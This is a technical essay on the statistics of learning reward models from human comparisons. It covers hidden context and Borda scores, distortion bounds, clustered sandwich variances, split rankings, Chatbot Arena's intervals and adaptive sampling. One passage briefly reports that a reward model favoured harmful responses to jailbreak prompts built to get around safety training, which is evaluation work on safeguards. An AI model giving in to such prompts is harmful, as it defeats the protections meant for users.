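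This win rate is called the Borda score, after the voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for uniformly random pairs and pointed out its consequences for RLHF. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers. Fitting a single reward averages over this context with the Borda rule, even if the developer did not intend to combine preferences that way.

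They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. High-income users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while low-income users need the information badly. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes and everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant gets a reward 1.39 lower than the answer that doesn't. This gap would be the same if the low-income users needed the information ten times as much.

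Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons with hidden context cannot always reveal which response has the higher average utility, even with unlimited data. They show that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility if the deviations of individual utilities from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution. This condition fails in the two-group example because annotators disagree more about responses with more of the feature.

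Rankings by Borda score and by average utility diverge in a synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The alternatives are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone assigns a the utility a. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is 2a or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still a. An alternative at 0.7 has a Borda score of 0.80, because people always prefer it to anything lower and prefer it half the time to alternatives from 0.8 upwards. An alternative at 0.9 has a higher average utility but a Borda score of only 0.50. The rewards they fitted followed the Borda scores closely.

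Near-duplicates also change the target, because they change D. If we add a paraphrase of response 1 to the three responses in the cycle and draw pairs from all four, a response's opponent is a version of response 1 half the time. This helps response 3, which usually beats response 1. The three scores were equal before, but now response 3 is 0.17 above response 1, which is 0.17 above response 2. Halpern and colleagues argue that language models make this problem especially likely, because they tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. The number of copies then reflects how the developer sampled responses and has little to do with what people prefer.

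Preprocessing can also change the voting rule. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. In the two-group example with large panels of annotators, the first response would win every majority vote, so the target would be infinite.

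The Borda result does not hold exactly for real reward models. If responses share features, the zero-gradient condition only makes sums of the errors weighted by g equal zero, so the predicted win rate of an individual response need not match its actual win rate. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, different responses are compared against different opponents, and their win rates are no longer comparable.

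### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility aggregating preferences in this way can lose. They define an alignment method's distortion as the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user whose utilities for two responses differ by d prefers the better one with probability σ(kd), where k measures how closely choices follow utility.

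If nothing limits how far the policy moves, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most D_k², where D_k = (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)). At k = 5, RLHF is therefore guaranteed to achieve about 16 per cent of the best average utility. If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee more than 1/D_k, which is about 39 per cent at k = 5.

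The proof of that limit uses the same flattening of the logistic curve as the two-group example. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The majority gets a tiny utility from every other response and nothing from the special one. The minority's strong preference moves the win rate less than in proportion to its strength, so some choice of group sizes makes every win rate exactly one half. At k = 5, the special response then has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but the comparisons do not distinguish it from them.

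A limit on the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction of three responses: a favourite, a runner-up and a niche response. Let k = 5. The responses have utilities 1, 0.2 and 0 for 97 per cent of users, and 0, 0 and 1 for the other 3 per cent. The runner-up beats the niche response in 71 per cent of direct comparisons and has more than six times its average utility. Against the favourite, however, the niche response wins 3.6 per cent of the time and the runner-up 3.2 per cent. If the design draws the favourite 150 times as often as either of the others, the comparisons with the favourite largely determine the fit, and the niche response receives a higher reward than the runner-up.

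This matters when the reference policy almost never produces the favourite, because the divergence limit then prevents the policy from choosing it, and RLHF moves towards the niche response. In the general construction, the distortion grows exponentially with k. The distortion can be unbounded if the design does not draw the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues add that this should worry users of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, because the leaderboard oversamples new and highly ranked models.

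The construction requires a large difference between the comparison design and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two coincide. In response, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch. It gives a finer analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

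Nash learning from human feedback avoids part of the problem by looking, without learning a reward, for a policy that no permitted rival policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the 1/D_k guarantee under every comparison design they consider. But it has no reward parameter θ*, so a developer who wants error bars on rewards needs another approach. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies bounds for utilities that are linear in a response's features. These bounds depend on the number of features rather than the number of candidates, so adding a duplicate candidate does not weaken them.

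### Enlarging the model

A developer can try to remove the misfit by modelling the differences between annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* lets annotators share one reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. For an annotator with profile c (age, education, experience with language models and so on), the first response wins with probability

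σ(s_γ(c) θᵀg), where s_γ(c) = ψ₀(c) + γᵀψ(c).

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and γ is a second parameter vector to estimate. The annotator reliably chooses the better response when s_γ(c) is large, chooses either response with equal probability when it is zero, and tends to choose the worse response when it is negative.

The fixed term ψ₀ sets the scale of the reward, which comparisons alone do not determine. It cannot set the scale if it is a linear combination of the entries of ψ, but the paper's condition on the information matrix rules out this case.

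This model solves the two-group example if the profile records each annotator's group. With ψ₀ = 1 and an indicator for the second group in ψ, the target is θ = 0.5 and γ = 6 for every choice of pairs with nonzero g. However, θ still depends on which group is the baseline. If it were the second group, θ would be 3.5, and a policy trained on that reward would behave as if β were seven times smaller.

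The loss is biconvex, meaning convex in θ for fixed γ and in γ for fixed θ, but it is not jointly convex because θ and γ multiply each other. The paper uses alternating gradient descent, which takes a step in θ, then a step in γ at the new θ, and repeats. If the starting point is close enough to the true parameters and the two parameter blocks interact only weakly in the Hessian, the squared error after T rounds is at most a term proportional to ρ^T, with ρ < 1, plus a sampling error of order 1/n.

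If T grows fast enough that nρ₁^T goes to zero for a constant ρ₁ < 1, the final iterate has the same normal limit as exact maximum likelihood. This is the earlier requirement that the optimiser come close enough to the minimum. With ρ₁ = 0.99 and 42,306 comparisons, nρ₁^T only falls below 1 after about 1,060 rounds. The information about θ is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ,

where the subtracted term is the cost of having to estimate γ as well. Inverting this matrix gives the variance of the reward parameters, and hence intervals for rewards.

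The paper tests these intervals in simulations with three reward parameters, two reliability parameters and 2,000 repetitions. Nominal 95 per cent intervals for the parameters contain the true value 94.8 to 95.8 per cent of the time at sample sizes from 200 to 600. Intervals for individual rewards do so 92 to 94 per cent of the time at the two smaller sizes and about 95 per cent of the time at 600. The intervals are not very informative, because with 600 comparisons the average interval for a parameter extends 0.63 on either side of the estimate, and no true parameter exceeds 0.5.

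The real-data application uses 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 2,048 features from the language model OPT-1.3B and 38 entries in the annotator profile. Respondents who were somewhat familiar with language models had an estimated reliability coefficient of 0.203, with an interval from 0.196 to 0.210. That interval is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the comparisons were independent. In fact, only 1,500 people supplied them, about 28 each, and a person's profile is the same in every comparison.

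The intervals for reward differences have another problem. The paper adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the responses. But both rewards depend on the same θ̂, so any error they share should cancel from the difference, as it did for the three scores earlier. In one example, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, while the interval for their difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. In a test on 805 prompts, the paper counts a tie whenever the interval contains zero. Under this rule, the model Zephyr-7B has a win rate of 50.373 per cent against Dolly-v2-7B, or only six more wins than losses.

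The paper also uses the standard errors to choose among responses. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic version returns the one with the highest lower confidence bound, so it avoids responses whose estimated reward is high but uncertain. With the pessimistic version, the expected gap in reward between the returned response and the best candidate shrinks like 1/√n, provided the data cover the features of the best responses.

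A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, served as the judge. The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons across five values of N and four variants of the method. For the basic variant, the gains were about 1 to 2 per cent, and the paper gives no error bars. The score for basic best-of-N fell from 294.7 with 40 candidates to 244.3 with 128. Pessimism raised the score with 128 candidates to 249.7, which recovers little of the drop. Both versions use the same fitted reward, so the experiment tests the penalty for uncertainty and does not show that modelling reliability improved the reward.

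The larger model can be wrong too. It requires any two annotators with positive reliability to rank all responses the same way, so it can't produce the three groups in the cycle. In the admissions example, it could describe the low-income students only by reversing their preferences on every other question as well. If the model is wrong, its parameters are also pseudo-true, and the paper's standard errors, which come from the inverse information matrix, are no longer valid in general. The developer also can't easily tell whether training started close enough to the truth, because none of the 2,048 reward parameters is known beforehand.

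If the relevant differences between annotators were not recorded, a developer can instead model their effect on the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version, each response's distribution is normal, with its own mean and variance. Fang and colleagues later added anchor labels to this model. The comparisons carry information about r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses explain, because r² does not depend on the model's unidentified scale.

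On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for labels about helpfulness, 0.77 for labels about harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data suggests that the method detected the change of instructions, even though the instructions were not part of its input. The standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. A version of the method with discrete utility levels reduced this to 13 per cent when each response was scored by a very low quantile of its estimated utility distribution. Scoring this way changes the goal from average utility to caution about divisive responses, and a developer has to decide whether that is appropriate.

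### Keeping the simple model and fixing the design

A developer can also accept that the Bradley–Terry model is only a summary and specify what it summarises by choosing a reference design in advance. θ* is then defined as the best fit under that design, whichever pairs the annotators actually see. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this for leaderboards in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their target is the set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits best when every pair of models has equal weight and prompts come from a fixed distribution. They prove a normal limit around this target without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

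The estimate then needs weights that correct for the difference between the actual and reference designs, in this case the inverse of each pair's selection probability. In the two-group example, suppose the reference design is half g = 1 and half g = 3, with a target of 0.90. If 90 per cent of the collected pairs have g = 3, an ordinary fit converges to 0.78. Weighting pairs with g = 1 by 5 and pairs with g = 3 by 5/9 restores the target of 0.90 but increases the variance. Weighting cannot restore the target if the collected data contain no pairs with g = 1.

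Sargent and colleagues can weight all pairs equally because a leaderboard has a finite number of them, 8,385 for 130 models. A reward model has to score open-ended text, where the possible pairs cannot be listed, so the developer must choose a distribution of prompts and responses, for example by fixing a set of prompts and the language model that answers them. The choice affects the result, and the data cannot determine which distribution to use. Even on a leaderboard, adding a near-copy of one model changes the reference design and can reorder the others, as adding the paraphrase did in the cycle example.

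Fixing the design also does not make the target equal to average utility. In the two-group example, any developer who uses the even mix will estimate 0.90, although the annotators' average θ is 2. A reference design of near-ties would bring the target close to 2, but with g = 0.1 a developer would need nearly 50,000 comparisons to reach the standard error of 0.09 that took 400 comparisons in the earlier example.

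## The sandwich variance with repeated annotators and rankings

A wrong preference model changes the target and also makes the Hessian A differ from the gradient covariance B. In the population used earlier, half of the annotators have θ = 0.5 and half have θ = 3.5. With an even mix of pairs with g = 1 and g = 3, the target is 0.90. Every comparison comes from a new annotator, so the data are independent.

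Both matrices weight a pair by g². A multiplies this weight by the label variance under the fitted model, σ(Δ*)(1 − σ(Δ*)), and B multiplies it by the actual mean squared prediction error.

| | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted win probability | 71.1% | 93.7% |
| True win probability | 79.7% | 90.9% |
| Label variance the model expects | 0.205 | 0.0588 |
| Actual mean squared error | 0.169 | 0.0837 |

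Averaging over the two kinds of pair gives A ≈ 0.367 and B ≈ 0.461. B is larger because the model expects too few upsets at g = 3, where each one has nine times the weight. With 10,000 comparisons, the inverse Hessian gives a standard error of 0.0165, while the sandwich gives the correct value of 0.0185. The inverse-Hessian standard error is about 11 per cent too small, and a nominal 95 per cent interval built from it covers the target 92 per cent of the time.

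The inverse Hessian can also give a standard error that is too large. It would be about 27 per cent too large if annotators chose the first response 65 per cent of the time at g = 1 and 99 per cent at g = 3, a steeper rise than the logistic curve allows. If all pairs had g = 1, A and B would be equal, because a model with one parameter can always match one win rate. For independent comparisons, misspecification of this kind usually makes a modest difference to the standard error.

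### Several comparisons from each annotator

Developers rarely hire a new person for every label. Suppose each annotator in the two-group population judges m randomly chosen pairs. An annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the second response more often than the model predicts, so their gradients average +0.22. The average is −0.22 for an annotator with θ = 3.5. The variance between annotators is therefore 0.22², or 0.050, out of a total of 0.461, so two gradients from the same annotator have a correlation of about 0.11.

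The variance of a sum of m such gradients is m times the variance of one gradient, multiplied by

1 + 0.11(m − 1).

Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. The next table applies it to 10,000 comparisons. "Ordinary sandwich" means the formula that treats every comparison as independent.

| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators | Design effect | True standard error | Coverage, inverse Hessian | Coverage, ordinary sandwich |
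|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.018 | 92% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.026 | 79% | 84% |
| 50 | 200 | 6.3 | 0.046 | 51% | 56% |

Dependence therefore matters far more here than misspecification alone. Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps. If the 200 annotators in the last row each judged 500 pairs instead of 50, the standard error would fall only from 0.046 to 0.043, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 200 people the developer happened to recruit.

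The correlation comes from differences between annotators. If they all had the same θ and made their mistakes independently, every gradient would have mean zero given the pair, whoever supplied the label, and one person could supply all 10,000 labels without affecting the standard error. But annotators differ in both their values and their habits. For example, some favour whichever response comes first, and some get careless towards the end of a session. Any such habit makes the errors in predicting that person's labels correlated.

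Uneven workloads increase the design effect. For annotators with m₁, m₂, … comparisons and n in total, it becomes 1 + 0.11(Σm_a²/n − 1). If 900 people judge one pair each and 100 people judge 91 pairs each, the average is still ten per person, but the design effect is about 9.9 instead of 2.0. If the prolific annotators also have different values from the rest, the target shifts towards their values, because the fit gives equal weight to each comparison rather than each person.

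### Estimating B from clusters

The repair is to add up the gradients within each annotator before squaring. If s_a is the sum of ∇ℓ(θ̂) over all comparisons by annotator a, the clustered estimate is

B̂ = (1/n) Σ_a s_a s_aᵀ,

and Â⁻¹B̂Â⁻¹/n is again the estimated covariance matrix of θ̂. The estimate Â does not change. Multiplying out s_a s_aᵀ produces the product of every two gradients from the same person, so the formula needs no assumption about how strong the dependence is or where it comes from. It does assume that different annotators are independent. One cannot avoid that assumption by including all products of gradients, since the gradients sum to zero at θ̂ and the estimate of B would be zero as well.

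The unit of data is now the annotator rather than the comparison, so the normal approximation and the variance estimate both require many annotators. If annotators contribute equally and their sums s_a are roughly normal, a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the target about 90 per cent of the time with ten annotators and about 85 per cent with five. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) for G clusters and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten clusters. The correction works less well if a few people supply most of the labels.

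Having more parameters than annotators causes a further problem. The PRISM application described earlier had 2,048 reward parameters and about 1,500 annotators with 28 comparisons each. A clustered B̂ from 1,500 annotators has rank at most 1,499, so the estimated variance would be zero in hundreds of directions in parameter space. A developer could still use it, with caution, for a few chosen quantities. If the correlation in those data were 0.11, as in the two-group example, the design effect would be 3.9 and the correct standard errors would be about twice the published ones.

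Comparisons can also share a prompt. Suppose five different annotators judge every pair in the two-group example. Labels on the same pair have correlated errors because the model misses that pair's true win rate. The correlation is only 0.016 here, but it could be much larger for a reward model that handles some prompts well and others badly. Annotators and prompts are then crossed clusters, since neither grouping contains the other. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller gave the standard solution for econometrics in 2011, which is to estimate B three times and combine the results:

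B̂ = B̂_annotator + B̂_prompt − B̂_both.

The last term groups comparisons that share both the annotator and the prompt, which the first two terms count twice. If nobody sees the same prompt twice, this term is the ordinary estimate for independent data. With ten comparisons per annotator and five per pair, the combined factor in the example is 1 + 0.11 × 9 + 0.016 × 4, or about 2.05. The numbers of annotators and prompts both have to be large. Because the last term is subtracted, the estimated variance of some combinations of parameters can be negative.

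Developers should cluster by prompt if they regard the prompts as a sample of what users will ask. If they care only about these particular prompts, they can treat them as fixed, and the model's errors on them are then part of the definition of the target and add nothing to the sampling variance.

### Rankings split into pairs

An annotator who has read four responses can rank all of them with little extra effort. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI turned each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs.

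The standard model for such data is the Plackett–Luce model. The annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the best of those that remain in the same way, and so on. For a ranking that puts response 1 first and response K last, the probability is

∏ⱼ exp(rⱼ) / [exp(rⱼ) + exp(rⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)].

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. For larger K, the order of any two responses in the ranking still follows the Bradley–Terry model if one ignores the rest. The ranking model relies on the strong assumption that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is on the list. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* acknowledges that critics often call this assumption overly restrictive, and that statisticians frequently accept it because it makes the mathematics tractable.

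One can fit the rewards by maximising the full ranking likelihood, or by splitting the rankings into pairs and applying the ordinary logistic loss. Splitting doesn't change the parameters being estimated, because each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model and its gradient therefore averages zero at the true parameters. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that the true scores minimise the divergence between the Plackett–Luce probabilities and the product of pairwise probabilities, provided the comparisons connect all the items. Zhu and colleagues had shown for linear rewards that both estimators converge under the Plackett–Luce model and that the full-likelihood estimator is asymptotically more efficient.

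The pairs are dependent, however. Take three equally good responses. If the first beats the second, it probably sits high in the ranking, and it beats the third with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Han and Xu point out that the information equality therefore fails for the split version, and they give a sandwich-type variance for it. When all the rewards are equal, their formulas reduce to a simple result:

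B = ((K + 1)/3) A.

The inverse Hessian understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3, even though the preference model is correct and no annotator has contributed more than one ranking. The same factor applies to every parameter of a linear reward. The table below uses this factor to show how many independent comparisons between randomly chosen responses from the same list would be equally informative.

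| Responses ranked | Pairs | Variance factor (K + 1)/3 | Worth when split | Worth with full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

A developer who treats the 36 pairs as independent would report a nominal 95 per cent interval that covers the target 72 per cent of the time. But splitting a ranking into pairs loses little efficiency. The split version retains 94 per cent of the full likelihood's efficiency for four responses and 87.5 per cent for nine. Han and Xu's simulations also show only slightly larger standard deviations for the split version. All these figures change when the rewards differ.

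When rankings are split into pairs, treating each ranking as a cluster and summing the gradients of its pairs before squaring gives a valid standard error. If each annotator supplies several rankings, the clusters should be annotators, which also accounts for the dependence within rankings.

Han and Xu recommend the split version partly because the variance formula for the full likelihood sums over all possible orderings, so the computation grows like K!. For eight items, it takes 720 times as much computation as the split formula, and they avoid the full likelihood for their horse-racing data, where up to 14 horses compete. This is less of an obstacle for a reward model, since the sample versions of A and B need only the rankings that annotators gave.

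When ranked lists differ in length, we must choose how to weight them. InstructGPT's loss divides each list's contribution by its number of pairs, so a pair from a list of four counts six times as much as a pair from a list of nine. If all rewards were equal, the most precise estimate would give it only twice the weight. Neither choice changes the target if the Plackett–Luce model is correct. If the model is wrong, the weights affect the target, and the full and split likelihoods generally have different targets.

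### How Arena computes its intervals

The best-known intervals based on human preferences are those on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the platform publishes a score with a 95 per cent interval for each model. Its method has changed several times.

The platform first used Elo ratings, the chess system in which each result slightly changes the two players' scores. These ratings depend on the order of the games, so the operators shuffled the votes 1,000 times, averaged the ratings, and took the intervals from the same runs. LMSYS, the group that founded the platform, acknowledged in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that these intervals were too wide, because they described the spread of a single Elo run and not of the published average. Shuffling would also not work for a Bradley–Terry fit, because the fit does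 not depend on the order of the votes and every shuffle would return the same scores.

After the change to Bradley–Terry scores, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues compared intervals from the bootstrap and the sandwich formula in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and preferred the sandwich after a simulation study. The bootstrap resamples the observed votes with replacement to form a dataset of the same size, refits the scores, and repeats this many times. The public leaderboard still used the bootstrap for some time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announces the switch to a closed formula from the central limit theorem for M-estimators and reports that the two methods gave nearly identical intervals. LMArena has since released its ranking code, which runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version, partly because it uses closed-form intervals.

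The inverse Hessian would not have been an adequate substitute for the sandwich variance. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform as counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. For two evenly matched models, this gives A = 0.5 and B = 1 − t, where t is the share of ties. The limiting variance of the score difference is therefore 4(1 − t), while A⁻¹ is 2 regardless of t. With 30 per cent ties, the inverse Hessian would make the standard error about 15 per cent too small.

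The close match between the old and new intervals shows that the formula was implemented correctly. It isn't evidence that votes are independent, because a bootstrap that resamples individual votes assumes independence, as the ordinary sandwich does. Huang and colleagues mention that the same or similar people may judge several prompts on the platform. The clustered sandwich would account for this, as would a bootstrap that resampled voters with all their votes. How much the intervals would widen depends on how many votes the most active voters cast and how much their tastes differ.

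Arena also converts the intervals into a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper endpoint exceeds its lower endpoint. Comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap is cautious. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference at the 5 per cent level needs a gap of 2.8. But the scores are not independent, and the interval for a single score depends on how one fixes the common level, as the three-response example showed. Intervals for the differences would avoid both problems.

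### Dropping two votes

Huang and colleagues had to remove only two of the 57,477 human votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset to change the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

They use influence functions because trying every set of votes would take too long. For two models close in rank, they calculate the first-order effect of each vote on the difference between the scores, remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and refit the model exactly. Any reversal they report is therefore real, though the search may miss smaller sets. The two votes stand out because both were upsets, with large prediction errors.

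A small standard error does not rule out this kind of fragility. Suppose two models meet a million times and the first wins 51 per cent of the votes. Its lead is 20 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. Yet removing 20,000 of its wins, or 2 per cent of all votes, erases the lead. With 100 million votes and the same win rate, it would still take 2 per cent. The standard error shrinks like 1/√n, but the share of votes that must be removed depends on the lead relative to the variability of a single vote, and that ratio does not shrink as n grows. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager, who developed the method in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), stress that a large dataset can be this sensitive even when the model is exactly correct.

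The figure of 0.003 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because a leader that two votes can unseat was practically tied with the runner-up. In a series of n votes between two nearly equal models, cancelling a lead of k standard errors takes about k√n removals. For a lead of two standard errors, that is 3.5 per cent of 3,355 votes but only 0.8 per cent of 57,477. The size of the datasets may therefore explain part of the contrast between Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, a smaller benchmark where the leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain its stability, but they also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between the scores.

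Allowing for ties helps only somewhat. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their bootstrap intervals overlapped, removing 29 votes was enough to bring another model into the group that shared first place. Random deletion is much less harmful. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other datasets it did so in every trial.

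Deliberate removal matters if some of the votes might not belong in the data. Suppose 1 per cent of a million votes between two equal models come from people who always vote for the first. Its win rate rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, an increase of ten standard errors, and collecting more votes from the same mixture makes the false lead look even more certain. The standard error measures variation between samples from one population of voters, so it does not account for the bias these voters introduce.

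### Freedman's objection

David Freedman argued in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006) that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance estimate, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics. He considered bias the larger problem and thought that better standard errors distract from it.

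The two-group population with independent comparisons illustrates his point. The sandwich raises the standard error by only 0.002, while the target lies about 60 standard errors below the annotators' average θ, so the correction does almost nothing for anyone who wants to estimate that average.

Defenders of the sandwich can invoke Freedman's exception by deliberately choosing a descriptive target. Arena defines its parameters as the minimiser of the expected logistic loss under the distribution of the data, which makes sense whether or not votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The score then summarises how often a model wins against the others, and the sandwich correctly describes the uncertainty of that summary. This defence is useful only if the summary is, and the summary still depends on who votes and which models are paired.

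His argument is weakest for dependent data, where the usual standard error can be badly wrong even if the model gives every pair the right probability and the target is therefore meaningful. Clustering corrects this error. With split rankings, for example, the target is the true parameter, but the variance is still off by a factor of (K + 1)/3. Repeated annotators also make the usual standard error wrong. If all pairs in the two-group population have g = 1, A equals B for a single comparison, but gradients from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.19, so with 50 comparisons per annotator the true standard error is 3.2 times the usual one.

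The objection still largely applies to reward models, because developers use the fitted reward to train a policy and seldom to describe past choices. Estimating B does not show whether the target is far from average utility. A developer learns more about this gap by fitting the reward separately to different kinds of pairs, such as those with g = 1 and g = 3 in the two-group population, and using clustered standard errors to check whether the fits differ by more than chance would explain.

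## Comparisons chosen in the light of earlier answers

Clustering accounts for dependence between labels that share an annotator or a prompt. It does not help when earlier labels determine which pairs annotators see next, because every new comparison would then belong to the same cluster as all the old ones.

In active learning, a developer fits a reward and then asks annotators about pairs on which it is uncertain. In iterative fine-tuning, a policy trained on one batch of labels generates the responses for the next, as in PILAF. Leaderboards also use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. Sargent and colleagues simulate two of Arena's rules for doing this. The 2024 rule favours pairs whose win rate would gain the most precision from one more vote. Their variant of the 2025 rule gives models in the top 30 per cent a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. It samples each pair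 in proportion to the product of the two weights, so a pair of top models is nine times as likely to appear as a pair of lower-ranked ones.

Platforms have a good reason to choose comparisons based on earlier answers. In another of the simulations, 10,000 evenly spread votes were enough to single out the best of ten models in 38 per cent of trials. Concentrating the votes on models still in contention for first place raised this to 52 per cent.

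### Uncorrelated errors, random information

Write H_{t−1} for everything recorded before comparison t, and suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The choice of pair t may depend on H_{t−1} in any way, but the gradient at θ* still averages zero for each pair separately, so

E[(σ(Δ*_t) − z_t) g_t | H_{t−1}] = 0.

Each gradient has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so the gradients form a *martingale difference sequence*. Gradients from different times are therefore uncorrelated, though not independent, and B needs no extra covariance terms.

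A central limit theorem exists for such sequences. It gives √n ∇L_n(θ*) → N(0, B) if no single gradient dominates the sum and

(1/n) Σ_t E[σ′(Δ*_t) g_t g_tᵀ | H_{t−1}] → B

for some fixed matrix B. The left-hand side is the average information in the comparisons. With independent data it settles down by the law of large numbers, but with adaptive data it can stay random however large n becomes. Premise 3 then fails.

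Suppose a developer collects 400 comparisons between two equally good responses and calculates a 95 per cent interval for the reward gap. If the interval excludes zero, the developer stops. Otherwise, the developer collects another 400 comparisons and recalculates the interval from all 800. Each label is a fair coin flip regardless of the earlier labels, yet the final interval misses the true gap of zero 8.3 per cent of the time instead of 5. With up to ten such checks, it misses 19 per cent of the time. The total information about this pair is 100 if the developer stops after the first batch and 200 otherwise, so it depends on the same errors that move the estimate.

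If the true gap were 0.5, the first interval would almost always exclude zero, so the developer would almost always stop at 400. The amount of information would then be nearly fixed, and the usual interval would be valid.

Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei generalized this requirement in 1982. They called a sampling rule *stable* if the accumulated information, divided by some non-random sequence, converges to a constant. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the condition for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly pick one of several options and observe a noisy reward. The number of times the algorithm picks each option must grow without limit, and its ratio to some non-random sequence must converge to 1. Under a stable rule, each option's average reward is asymptotically normal and the usual standard errors are correct.

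### When two options tie

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, violates this condition in an important case. It keeps a probability distribution for each option's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. As it learns, it picks the better options more often.

*Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports 10,000 runs of Thompson sampling with 10,000 rounds each. When one option was better by one unit, the counts settled, and the worse option was picked close to 2 log n times in n rounds, or only about 18 times in 10,000. Its average is still asymptotically normal, but the error shrinks like 1/√(log n) instead of 1/√n.

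When the two options were equally good, the share of picks that went to a given option varied across runs and looked uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In about one run in ten, that option received less than a tenth of the picks. Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution covered the true means too rarely.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, ran Thompson sampling for 1,000 rounds on two options with mean zero and normal noise. They plotted the standardised error of the ordinary sample mean over many runs, and its distribution was visibly not normal. An option whose early results are low by chance is picked less often afterwards, so its average tends to stay low, whereas an option whose early results are high is picked more often and its average moves back towards the true mean. Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright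 (2025), in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, also found a downward bias with a different algorithm, where the standardised errors averaged −0.07 over 1,000 trials.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same trouble. After 10,000 rounds, no algorithm can tell a gap of 0.001 from zero. More data resolves that gap, but a smaller one still behaves like a tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore require intervals to be *uniformly* valid, meaning that a single sample size is large enough for every gap. Reward learning also produces near-ties, because neighbours on a leaderboard have similar scores and a policy late in fine-tuning writes responses of similar quality.

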